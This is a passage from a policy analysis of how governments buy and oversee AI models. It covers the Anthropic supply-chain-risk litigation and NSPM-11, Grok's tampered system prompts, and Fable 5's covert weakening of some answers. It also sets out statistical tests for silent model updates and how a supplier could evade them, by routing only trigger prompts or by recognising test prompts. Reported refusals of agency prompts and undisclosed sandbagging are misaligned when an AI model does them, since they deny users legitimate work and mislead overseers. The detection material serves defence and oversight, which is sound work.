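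Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it enough that Anthropic admittedly "encodes restrictions into Claude" before handing it over, so he did not need to find that the company could access a deployed model. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the argument over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court described one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency thought the limits malicious.

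Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the department could keep its present version out of Anthropic's reach, but it would eventually want a better one, which Anthropic would also have made. The majority saw no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motives.

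Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluding that it requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had openly declared its restrictions and enforced them honestly. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and found no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

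The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower law, so the designation under that law fell while the other stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

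The government probably has the legal power to exclude a supplier over a secret loyalty whichever judges' reading prevails, though it would still need some evidence that the loyalty exists. The judges disagreed about restrictions that a supplier announces. A loyalty that an executive or engineer hid in a model would be manipulation on the majority's reading, and also the sort of deceptive act that Henderson thought the law was meant for. The act's "any person" covers an American executive, whereas the California law's "adversary" might not.

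The majority's reading may even make such evidence harder to get. If a supplier that openly restricts its model can be designated a security risk, other suppliers have a reason to be less open about how they train theirs, and reviewers depend heavily on what suppliers tell them. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a fair case on the other side, arguing that the California decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who does not know whether a model will refuse an order has a real problem, even if the supplier has said openly that it might.

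### What a fixed version would and would not settle

Over six months, the dispute shifted from what Anthropic could do to a deployed model to what it might build into the next one. Version pinning protects well against changes to a deployed model but poorly against something built into a new one.

| Worry | Does a fixed version on the department's own systems help? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier disables or alters the model during an operation | Yes, if the supplier cannot reach the servers | Whoever runs the servers could still swap the file or change the instructions |
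| The model gets worse as the supplier adds data | Yes, because the weights stay the same | The model's knowledge goes out of date |
| The model arrives with a hidden bias or backdoor | No | The department keeps using the compromised version |
| The next version contains a new restriction or a secret loyalty | Only until the department adopts that version | Reviewers have to find it |

The majority's description of Claude's training helps explain why the last two rows are difficult. Anthropic disables some dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution of general principles, which Amodei describes as giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Someone at a developer who wanted Claude or a rival model to favour a particular person could use much the same training methods and leave that principle out of the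 published document. A buyer looking at the weights could not tell a secret restriction from an announced one, because the weights are just a very long list of numbers.

The California court found that Anthropic's two prohibitions for military users were purely contractual, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. The government's strongest point was that Anthropic might train a future version to refuse the prohibited uses. Requiring approval before each replacement would be the natural protection against that, because testers can usually find a new refusal to help with military work by asking the model to do the tasks that matter to them.

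Both laws allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Fixing the model version and thoroughly testing each replacement seems an obvious example of such a measure. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by the department's main contractors.

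### The rule on modification

President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, two weeks after the D.C. Circuit heard the case. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. A benefits office would not normally be covered. Section 2(c) requires these agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system that staff depend on for their missions:

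- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- "materially modify" it without the federal government's knowledge and approval

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches", but the rule on modification covers more than kill switches.

The memorandum bans the ability to change a model without approval, which is stricter than banning the change itself. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could promise never to make such a change and still be able to make it, so a contract clause alone cannot satisfy section 2(c), read literally. The agency would need "other means", such as running the model on systems that the supplier cannot reach. Anthropic's arrangement for classified networks, as the California record describes it, appears to have met this requirement already, at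 least for deployed versions. The Pentagon excluded the company three months before the White House wrote the rule.

The memorandum does not define "materially modify". A new set of weights should surely count. A rewritten system prompt, a new filter or a shorter reasoning time might not, though each can change a model's answers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is stricter, since it leaves out "materially" and requires "prior approval". A cautious contracting officer could follow the fact sheet and write a clause that covers every component, with a simple approval process for small changes. But the memorandum is the operative text, and a supplier could reasonably insist on "materially".

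It is also unclear what the government has to know. Suppose an intelligence office runs version A of a model on its own servers to assess threats, and the supplier submits version B for approval. An engineer at the supplier has trained version B to play down reports about one foreign company, but the supplier's managers don't know this and describe the new version accurately as far as they know. The office tests version B and approves it. The government has then knowingly agreed to the new version without knowing that it plays down those reports.

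A lawyer could argue that the engineer's change breached the contract because it was a separate modification made without the government's knowledge. That argument would help the government recover money or end the contract after someone discovered the loyalty, but it would not keep version B off the servers in October. If the loyalty had been in version A from the start, there would have been no modification to approve.

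Section 2(c) works better against an outside intruder. A foreign intelligence service that swapped the weights on a military server would plainly be an "adversary" making a change without approval, and agencies must ensure that it lacks the capability to do so. Agencies can do this with access controls and regular checks of the file's hash. The rule could also stop a supplier from deploying an unannounced version, which a reporting duty alone cannot do.

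The rule restrains commercial entities and adversaries, but not government officials. It requires approval from the "Federal Government" without naming an office. A minister or general who wanted a secretly loyal model, the danger that Davidson and colleagues warned about, might have authority over the staff who approve changes. The memorandum also allows agencies to customise models internally. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) explains that the department wants intellectual property rights that let it modify and upgrade its AI systems "with or without" the supplier's participation. There are good reasons for this, since a military cannot always wait for a company's engineers. But the department could then retrain a model, and section 2(c) would not require anyone outside the department to examine the result. Requiring a second approval from an independent office, such as an inspector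 general, would be inexpensive.

### Enforcement and guidance

Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. A single discovery of a secret loyalty may not count as a repeated pattern, particularly if a rogue employee was responsible. The government could still end the contract, but section 3(b) would not require it to. Agency heads can also grant exceptions of up to a year where a supplier is necessary for national security, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

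Removing a model can take a long time even when the government is sure it wants to. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most. For up to six months, parts of the military could keep using a model whose maker the department had called hostile. This was less risky because Anthropic could not change the deployed versions. The delay would have been much more worrying if the model had contained a secret loyalty.

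The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. Four were due within 90 days, by 3 September: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a classified annex and a roadmap for access to advanced computing. Others were due within 120 days, by 3 October, including faster purchasing procedures, a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.

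The testing methods matter most here. They have to cover "conformity verification", which presumably means checking that a system in use is still the one the government approved, and "sustainment", or keeping a system fit for use over time. Requirements to hash the deployed file and keep a copy of every approved version would fit under those headings. But the October deadline was for sending the methods to White House officials for review, and they were to be published only "where appropriate". Some of the guidance may be classified, so a supplier might learn from its own contract what "materially modify" means, while outsiders might never find out. Secrecy would also keep the test methods from attackers.

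Under section 4(c), the defence and energy secretaries and the intelligence chiefs must form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with vetting staff. If a model is most likely to acquire a secret loyalty through an insider at the developer, vetting may do more good than anything in section 2(c), although it would do little to stop the company's own leaders from planting one.

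### Thirty days to field a new model

Re-review takes time, and NSPM-11 calls for agencies to move quickly. Section 2(a) calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Section 4(a) directs agencies to update their purchasing so they can adopt new models quickly from several suppliers and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

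Hegseth issued the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026. The California court cites it as the source of the instruction to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. The strategy also directs the department's AI office to work with suppliers so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy.

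Those 30 days have to cover everything between public release and use: the cloud company's tests, the department's own evaluation, the security approval and installation on the networks. If the cloud company needs ten days and installation takes five, the department has 15 days to test the model, investigate anything odd, question the supplier and decide. If a tester finds a suspicious pattern on day 12, the easiest course is to approve the model and keep looking. A supplier that wants to win contracts also has little reason to encourage a longer review. A contract could give the department more time by requiring access to models before their public release.

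The demand for several suppliers adds to the review work. If four companies each released a new model every two months, the department would have 24 reviews a year, or roughly one every 15 days. But staff could put the same question to models from different companies and look into the disagreements, and the department could reject a version from one supplier and still have three others to use. If it depended on one company, rejecting a version would be hard, and the right to approve changes would give it little control.

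A faster update schedule raises the chance of receiving a compromised model but does not necessarily increase the expected time spent using one. Suppose each new version independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a secret loyalty (nobody knows the real figure), and tests never detect it. A department that adopts six versions a year has about a 0.6% chance of receiving at least one compromised version that year, against 0.1% for a department that adopts one. But each version stays in service for two months instead of twelve, so the expected time under a disloyal model is 0.012 months a year for both departments.

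So the main harm from speed is probably a weaker review. The frequency of updates would matter more in its own right if a loyalty could cause damage within a day, for instance through a leaked password, or could spread to later versions. Otherwise, the slower department is better off only if it uses the extra time to find things the faster one would miss. More of the same tests would add little, since a computer can run 100,000 prompts in a short time. Extra weeks are more useful for work that needs people, such as following up strange answers, examining the model's internals where the supplier allows it, and checking how the supplier trained the new version.

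The text of NSPM-11 leaves room for a compromise. Section 2(a) refers to "rapid experimentation and validation", and section 2(c) protects systems that staff "depend on for their missions". An agency could therefore give its staff a new model within 30 days for experiments and routine drafting, while analysts and commanders kept the approved version until a longer review was complete. The delay would apply to the uses where a disloyal model could do the most harm, and the agency would have both versions running side by side on real work in the meantime.

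This arrangement works only if the agency can keep the old version. On a classified network, the agency has the weights on systems the supplier cannot reach, so it needs only a licence to keep using them and enough computers to run both models. An office that uses the model through the supplier's servers does not have the weights, so it can keep version A only as long as the supplier agrees to run it.

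## Hosted models: fixed versions, Grok's altered instructions and tests for silent updates

Snapshots give agencies that use hosted models some stability, usually for a year or two. But a snapshot may not cover the instructions and filters around the model, and it was the instructions that caused xAI's chatbot Grok to misbehave in May and July 2025. A snapshot can also become unavailable overnight, as two Anthropic models did in June 2026. Customers can look for silent updates by comparing a model's answers over time. The newest tests are cheap and sensitive, but they are much better at detecting retraining than changes that affect only rare requests.

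### What a snapshot promises

A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one version until OpenAI retires it, while a name such as "chat-latest" is an alias, which the supplier can point at a newer model at any time. An agency whose software requests an alias has in effect agreed to every upgrade in advance. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. The entry also calls chat-latest a "snapshot", so a contract should give the exact dated name rather than promise "a snapshot". When xAI pointed its alias "grok-voice-latest" at a new voice model on 14 October, sessions using the alias switched automatically, according to xAI's *Release Notes*.

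Suppliers describe the stability of snapshots fairly loosely. *Backward compatibility*, a 2025 section of OpenAI's technical reference, recommended pinned versions as the best way to get consistent output and told customers to write their own tests as well. This is advice to programmers, and an agency that wanted an enforceable guarantee would have to put one in its contract. Anthropic's statement that it leaves existing model IDs unchanged is firmer. However, its *Model deprecations* page defines a "legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates", which suggests that newer models might receive some. These updates may be harmless, such as repairs to the serving software, but a buyer should ask about them.

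### How long a snapshot lasts

Suppliers retire old models to free computers for new ones, and their notice periods vary widely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, criticised xAI for retiring eight models in May 2026 with only two weeks' notice.

| Supplier | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
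| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| xAI | 2 weeks for the models retired in May 2026 | They failed for those models; for an image model retired in November, a different model answers |

An error message is inconvenient, but it is safer than a substitution because an agency cannot overlook it. xAI kept the image model's old name working but sent the requests to a newer model at a low quality setting. xAI announced this in advance, but an agency that missed the announcement would have been using an unapproved model under an approved name.

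The stated notice periods also have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for "safety or compliance concerns". On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, although it promises six for generally available models, and it does not explain the difference on its retirement page. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the version of its cloud service that it manages. Anthropic emails customers of its own API about retirements but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. This matters to agencies because they often buy through a cloud company.

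OpenAI's first GPT-5 snapshot dates from August 2025 and is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. If every snapshot lasted that long, an agency with a five-year contract would have to adopt a replacement about three times. Someone who wanted a secretly loyal model inside the agency could therefore add the loyalty to a new version and wait for the agency to adopt it. The delay still has some value, because other customers and researchers will have used the new version for months before the agency does, and one of them may find the loyalty unless it activates only in that agency's files.

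### Grok's altered instructions

In 2025 xAI had to reverse three changes to the standing instructions of Grok, its chatbot, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, which covered the next incident, noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that an employee had made the February change without asking anyone for confirmation. Of the three changes, it came closest to a secret loyalty, since it protected particular people. It was poorly hidden because xAI deliberately let users see Grok's instructions.

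The May change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, according to an xAI statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. Users noticed, and the behaviour stopped within hours. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reported that an employee had made the change, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the employee had got around xAI's review process for prompt changes.

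xAI promised three improvements. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that handled requests before they reached the model. The update unexpectedly added old instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Under these instructions, Grok also had to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. xAI's staff saw the replies the next morning and tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible.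 The company switched the bot off that afternoon, 16 hours after the update.

Although xAI promised in May to publish its prompts, the July fault could not be found in the published versions. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in their history. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

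On 14 July 2025, six days after xAI switched off its Grok bot on X, the Pentagon's AI office announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, GSA announced that federal agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency. Agencies would probably not have received the faulty instructions, since both incidents involved the bot, and xAI said the July one affected none of its other services.

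### What a pin would have to cover

Pinning Grok's weights would not have prevented either incident. xAI said the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, and the May change was to the prompt.

To prevent such changes, a pin has to cover every instruction that reaches the model, including any the customer did not write. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI's published system prompts include text that the company adds before API customers' requests. An agency could therefore write its own system prompt for Grok and still not control all of the model's instructions. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that OpenAI and Google published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its website and mobile apps, but these do not apply to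 its API.

Instructions are short text files, so a supplier could easily hash them and send the hash with every answer. The supplier should hash the complete set of instructions just before it goes into the model. In the July incident, a hash of the prompt file xAI's staff had reviewed would presumably have looked fine, because other code added the old instructions. The customer would still rely on the supplier to report the hash honestly, but an employee who altered a prompt without permission would have to tamper with the reporting as well.

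Freezing the instructions can delay repairs, because suppliers also edit them to fix faults quickly. In July 2025, for example, xAI addressed Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions by adding a line to the prompts that told the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (Willison, 2025). An agency that had frozen the old instructions would have kept the fault until it approved the repair. A contract could allow emergency changes if the supplier sends the old and new text the same day.

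The Grok cases also weaken Banerjee's argument that colleagues would spot a disloyal instruction in plain text. An xAI employee got a political instruction into a live product despite the review process, and forgotten instructions remained in the code until an update reactivated them. Users and staff caught both because the results were as conspicuous as GPT-4o's flattery.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

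Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable the models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in.

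Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

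Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. These customers got none, and a pin in their contracts would not have helped, since a supplier cannot keep serving a model against a government order. The same thing could happen again. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer with an older version already tested and approved could have gone back to it. An agency without one would have been under pressure to accept whatever was available, with little time for a new review.

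When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique. The filter also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. A customer who requested "claude-fable-5" in both June and July would have used the same name and, as far as Anthropic's account goes, the same weights, but in July some answers would have come from another model.

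Fable 5's safeguards had already changed once, in the model's first two days. At launch, the product gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document, estimating that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This was not a secret loyalty, because Anthropic disclosed the restriction and was not serving a hidden principal. But the case shows that a supplier can make a hosted model behave differently on a small class of requests and hide the difference from the user.

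### Comparing answers with a stored baseline

A customer can test whether a model has changed, without relying on the supplier's word, by comparing many earlier answers with many later ones. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It needs many answers because a model's output is partly random, so an unchanged model will often give two different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out this approach for hosted models.

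The benefits agency could have run such a test as follows:

1. In March, while version A is in service, it writes 25 prompts, sends each one ten times and stores the 250 answers.
2. In June it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects 250 more.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program computes a similarity score, such as the share of positions at which the two texts have the same character.
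4. The program averages these scores within the March answers, within the June answers, and between March and June. It adds the two "within" averages and subtracts twice the "between" average.
5. It shuffles the "March" and "June" labels at random among the answers to each prompt and repeats the calculation, 1,000 times over.
6. If the real result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the agency concludes that the model has changed.

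Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within March, 0.42 within June and 0.35 between the two. The result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. For an unchanged model it should be close to zero, because a June answer would resemble a March answer as much as it resembles another June answer. The shuffles show how far the result can differ from zero by chance. If only eight of the 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

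Gao and colleagues' preferred test of this kind caught a typical alteration 77% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. They then checked 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. Those weights gave them a trustworthy baseline, but a customer of a closed model can compare new answers only with the model's earlier ones, so it needs to collect answers before it suspects a change.

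At $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 250 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about 19 cents, plus a little for the prompts. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. With the 95% threshold, an agency that tested an unchanged model every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. A 99.9% threshold would cut that to about one every three years, but the test would miss more real changes.

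### More sensitive tests

More recent methods get more information from each answer. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some suppliers give customers the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

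Its developers compared the test with older methods on slightly altered models. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. Their test reached 0.915, and tracking the model's marks on a set of algebra questions reached 0.878. The test from *Model Equality Testing* can catch substantial alterations, but it reached only 0.670 on these slight ones.

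They also monitored 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or roughly one service in seven. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because their weights are published. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The changes could well have been ordinary maintenance, and nobody confirmed most of them.

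Many suppliers do not provide log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that works without them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the customer can detect this from the answers alone. The test was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

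Border inputs work best at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update raises the model's internal score for one of them by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 52.5%, and the customer would need about 6,300 answers from before the update and another 6,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises from 50% to over 99.9%, and the customer could detect the change with a dozen answers.

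Anthropic has made this test harder by removing the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Its newer models already rejected any value but the default. It recommends guiding the model through prompts instead, which is reasonable for ordinary users but does not help with this test. An agency could ask for temperature control and log probabilities in its contract, perhaps only for a testing account. GSA's clause already requires suppliers to make best efforts to provide testing tools, and these would be inexpensive.

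### What the tests miss

Methods that look for any change in the weights have an advantage over ordinary quality tests. Retraining a model to favour one company will usually shift its probabilities slightly on unrelated prompts too, so a sensitive test might detect the change without mentioning the company. The agency would learn that the model had changed, and on which day, but not that version B was disloyal. If the contract pinned the version, any confirmed change to the weights would be a breach and a reason to investigate. Without a pin, the agency would have no easy way to tell whether the change was a routine update.

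A change that leaves ordinary requests untouched is much harder to find. An insider could add a rule to the serving software that adds an instruction, or sends the request to another model, only when a prompt names a particular company. Test prompts that don't mention the company would still go to the approved model with the approved instructions, so even a perfect statistical test would find nothing. Fable 5's original safeguards affected only about three requests in 10,000, and the critics learned of them from Anthropic's document, not from the answers. To find a hidden rule like this, the agency would have to include the trigger in its prompts without knowing what it is.

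A dishonest supplier could also evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined suppliers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Tests based on text alone worked poorly when the supplier used a compressed copy of the same model, sent only some requests to the substitute, or recognised the test questions and answered them with the real model. A supplier could easily recognise the same 25 prompts arriving every morning from one account. An agency should send them from the accounts its caseworkers use, spread them through the day's work, and keep some prompts in reserve.

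False alarms can have technical causes as well as statistical ones. New chips or serving software can change a model's calculations in the last decimal places, and a test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning may also detect those changes. The supplier will often have an innocent explanation that the agency can seldom check from the model's answers. An investigator could learn more from a copy of version A, but the customer of a hosted model can get one only if someone else has kept it.

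## Software source-code escrow: how it works and how often it has helped

Software customers have paid third parties to keep copies of their suppliers' code since the 1970s, according to *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)*, a guide by the escrow agent EscrowTech. They mostly do it in case the supplier fails. Agents rarely have to release the code, and many deposits are incomplete, so lawyers disagree about whether escrow is worth the fee. A standard agreement would probably not entitle a customer to the code if it suspected a financially healthy supplier of tampering.

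### What the supplier deposits

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, which computers run. Suppliers usually deliver only the object code. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (Raymond, 2007) compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to the recipe. If the chef dies, customers who have only had the meal can't make it again. Software customers could sue a supplier that breaks a promise to maintain its software, but as the consultant Roger Clarke points out, having a contract doesn't in itself get bugs fixed.

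An escrow agreement has three parties: the supplier, the customer and the agent who holds the deposit. Agencies of the Australian state of New South Wales must buy technology under the NSW Government's *ICT Purchasing Framework*, which has a separate standard contract for purchases that are high risk or cost more than A$1 million. The December 2024 version of that contract, the NSW Government's *ICT Purchasing Framework ICTA agreement* (2024), includes a full, ready-made escrow deed. The state added AI clauses to its templates in August 2025, according to the NSW Government's *ICT Services Scheme* page.

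Once the three parties sign the deed, the supplier has 14 days to deposit the version then in use. It must make a new deposit within 14 days of any update or material change. Each deposit must contain enough for "a competent programmer" to maintain the software, including documentation and a list of other companies' programs it needs. The supplier also fills in a form stating which computer, operating system and compiler to use, which outside components are missing from the deposit, and the steps for building the program. Without those details, someone unfamiliar with the software might not be able to build a working program from the code.

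Commercial agreements may allow longer gaps. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement (Delaware)*, a template, ties deposits to major and minor releases or sets a minimum frequency, such as quarterly. A supplier that released a new version every two weeks but deposited only once a quarter would leave out about five of every six versions. If one of those versions contained a hidden function that the supplier removed before the next deposit, the agent would never receive the function's code. The New South Wales deadline is much better, but a version used for only a week might still never be deposited, because the supplier deposits only the version in use at the time.

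### Release conditions and disputes

The New South Wales deed lets the customer request the deposit if the supplier does any of the following:

- becomes insolvent in a way that entitles the customer to end the main contract
- goes out of business
- stops maintaining or supporting the software
- breaches the escrow deed
- breaches the main contract, which then ends for that reason
- transfers the copyright in the software to someone else

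If the supplier does not object, the agent must release the deposit within two business days. A supplier that objects must provide "substantial evidence" that the event did not happen. Even then, the agent must release the deposit within seven days of the objection unless a court orders otherwise.

Many American agreements favour the supplier. A clause collected by Law Insider, a database of contract terms, lets the supplier block a release by sending "contrary instructions", a written statement that no release condition has occurred or that the supplier has fixed the problem. The agent then keeps the deposit until the two sides agree, a dispute process ends or a court decides. Raymond describes this as the more common arrangement. The alternative is "demand release", in which the agent hands over the code at once and the supplier has to seek a remedy afterwards. Waiting for an arbitrator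 can take months, which is too long for a customer whose payroll system has failed. Demand release avoids that delay, but the customer will already have seen the code if the supplier later wins its case.

Under the New South Wales deed, the customer gets a licence to the released code, on terms consistent with the main contract, but does not become its owner. The licence should cover running and repairing the program, but an agency that wanted to show the code to outside investigators would have to check whether its contract allowed this.

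### How thoroughly anyone checks the deposit

By default, the agent mostly stores the deposit. The New South Wales deed makes the agent responsible for keeping the material safe but not for checking whether it is complete or accurate. The customer may test the material after giving the supplier seven days' notice.

Agents sell more thorough checks as an extra. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* offered tests of the source code with written reports as early as 2000. Ezel's template has three levels of checking, all at the customer's expense: an inventory, a compilation and a full build. *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes that the price of escrow depends partly on the level of checking. Some agents will also compare the program they build with the one the customer uses.

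| Level | What the tester does | What a pass establishes | Would it expose a hidden function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Opens the deposit and checks the files against the supplier's list | The files exist and are readable | No |
| Compilation | Runs the source code through the compiler | The code is complete enough to compile | No |
| Full build | Follows the supplier's instructions on a clean computer and runs the result | Someone else could rebuild the product | Only if an ordinary test happened to trigger it |
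| Comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the customer's copy | The deposit matches the product in use | Possibly, if the supplier had left the function out of the deposit |

If the supplier put the hidden function in both the deposit and the product, the comparison would show no difference, and someone would have to read the code to find it. Comparisons also produce false alarms. Compilers often write dates and folder names into the programs they produce, so two builds of the same code can have different hashes. A tester can instead compare what the two programs do, but would probably miss a function that rarely activates.

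Ezel's template also has the agent record hashes when a deposit arrives, which would reveal later changes in storage but not a wrong deposit.

Evidence on how many deposits are defective is poor. The most widely quoted figures, which lawyers and escrow companies attribute to the American agent Iron Mountain, date from the 2000s. More than nine in ten of the deposits it analysed were reportedly incomplete, and about three-quarters needed more input from the developer before they would compile. Iron Mountain sold verification services, so it had an interest in publicising these figures, and the deposits were not a random sample. "Incomplete" could also mean a single missing component, which a supplier still in business can send the same day. But untested deposits are unlikely to be any better, and a missing component is much harder to get once the supplier's programmers have left. SCL's *Escrow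 Agreements* lists the fear that the code will be "incomplete or incomprehensible" among customers' usual concerns.

### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

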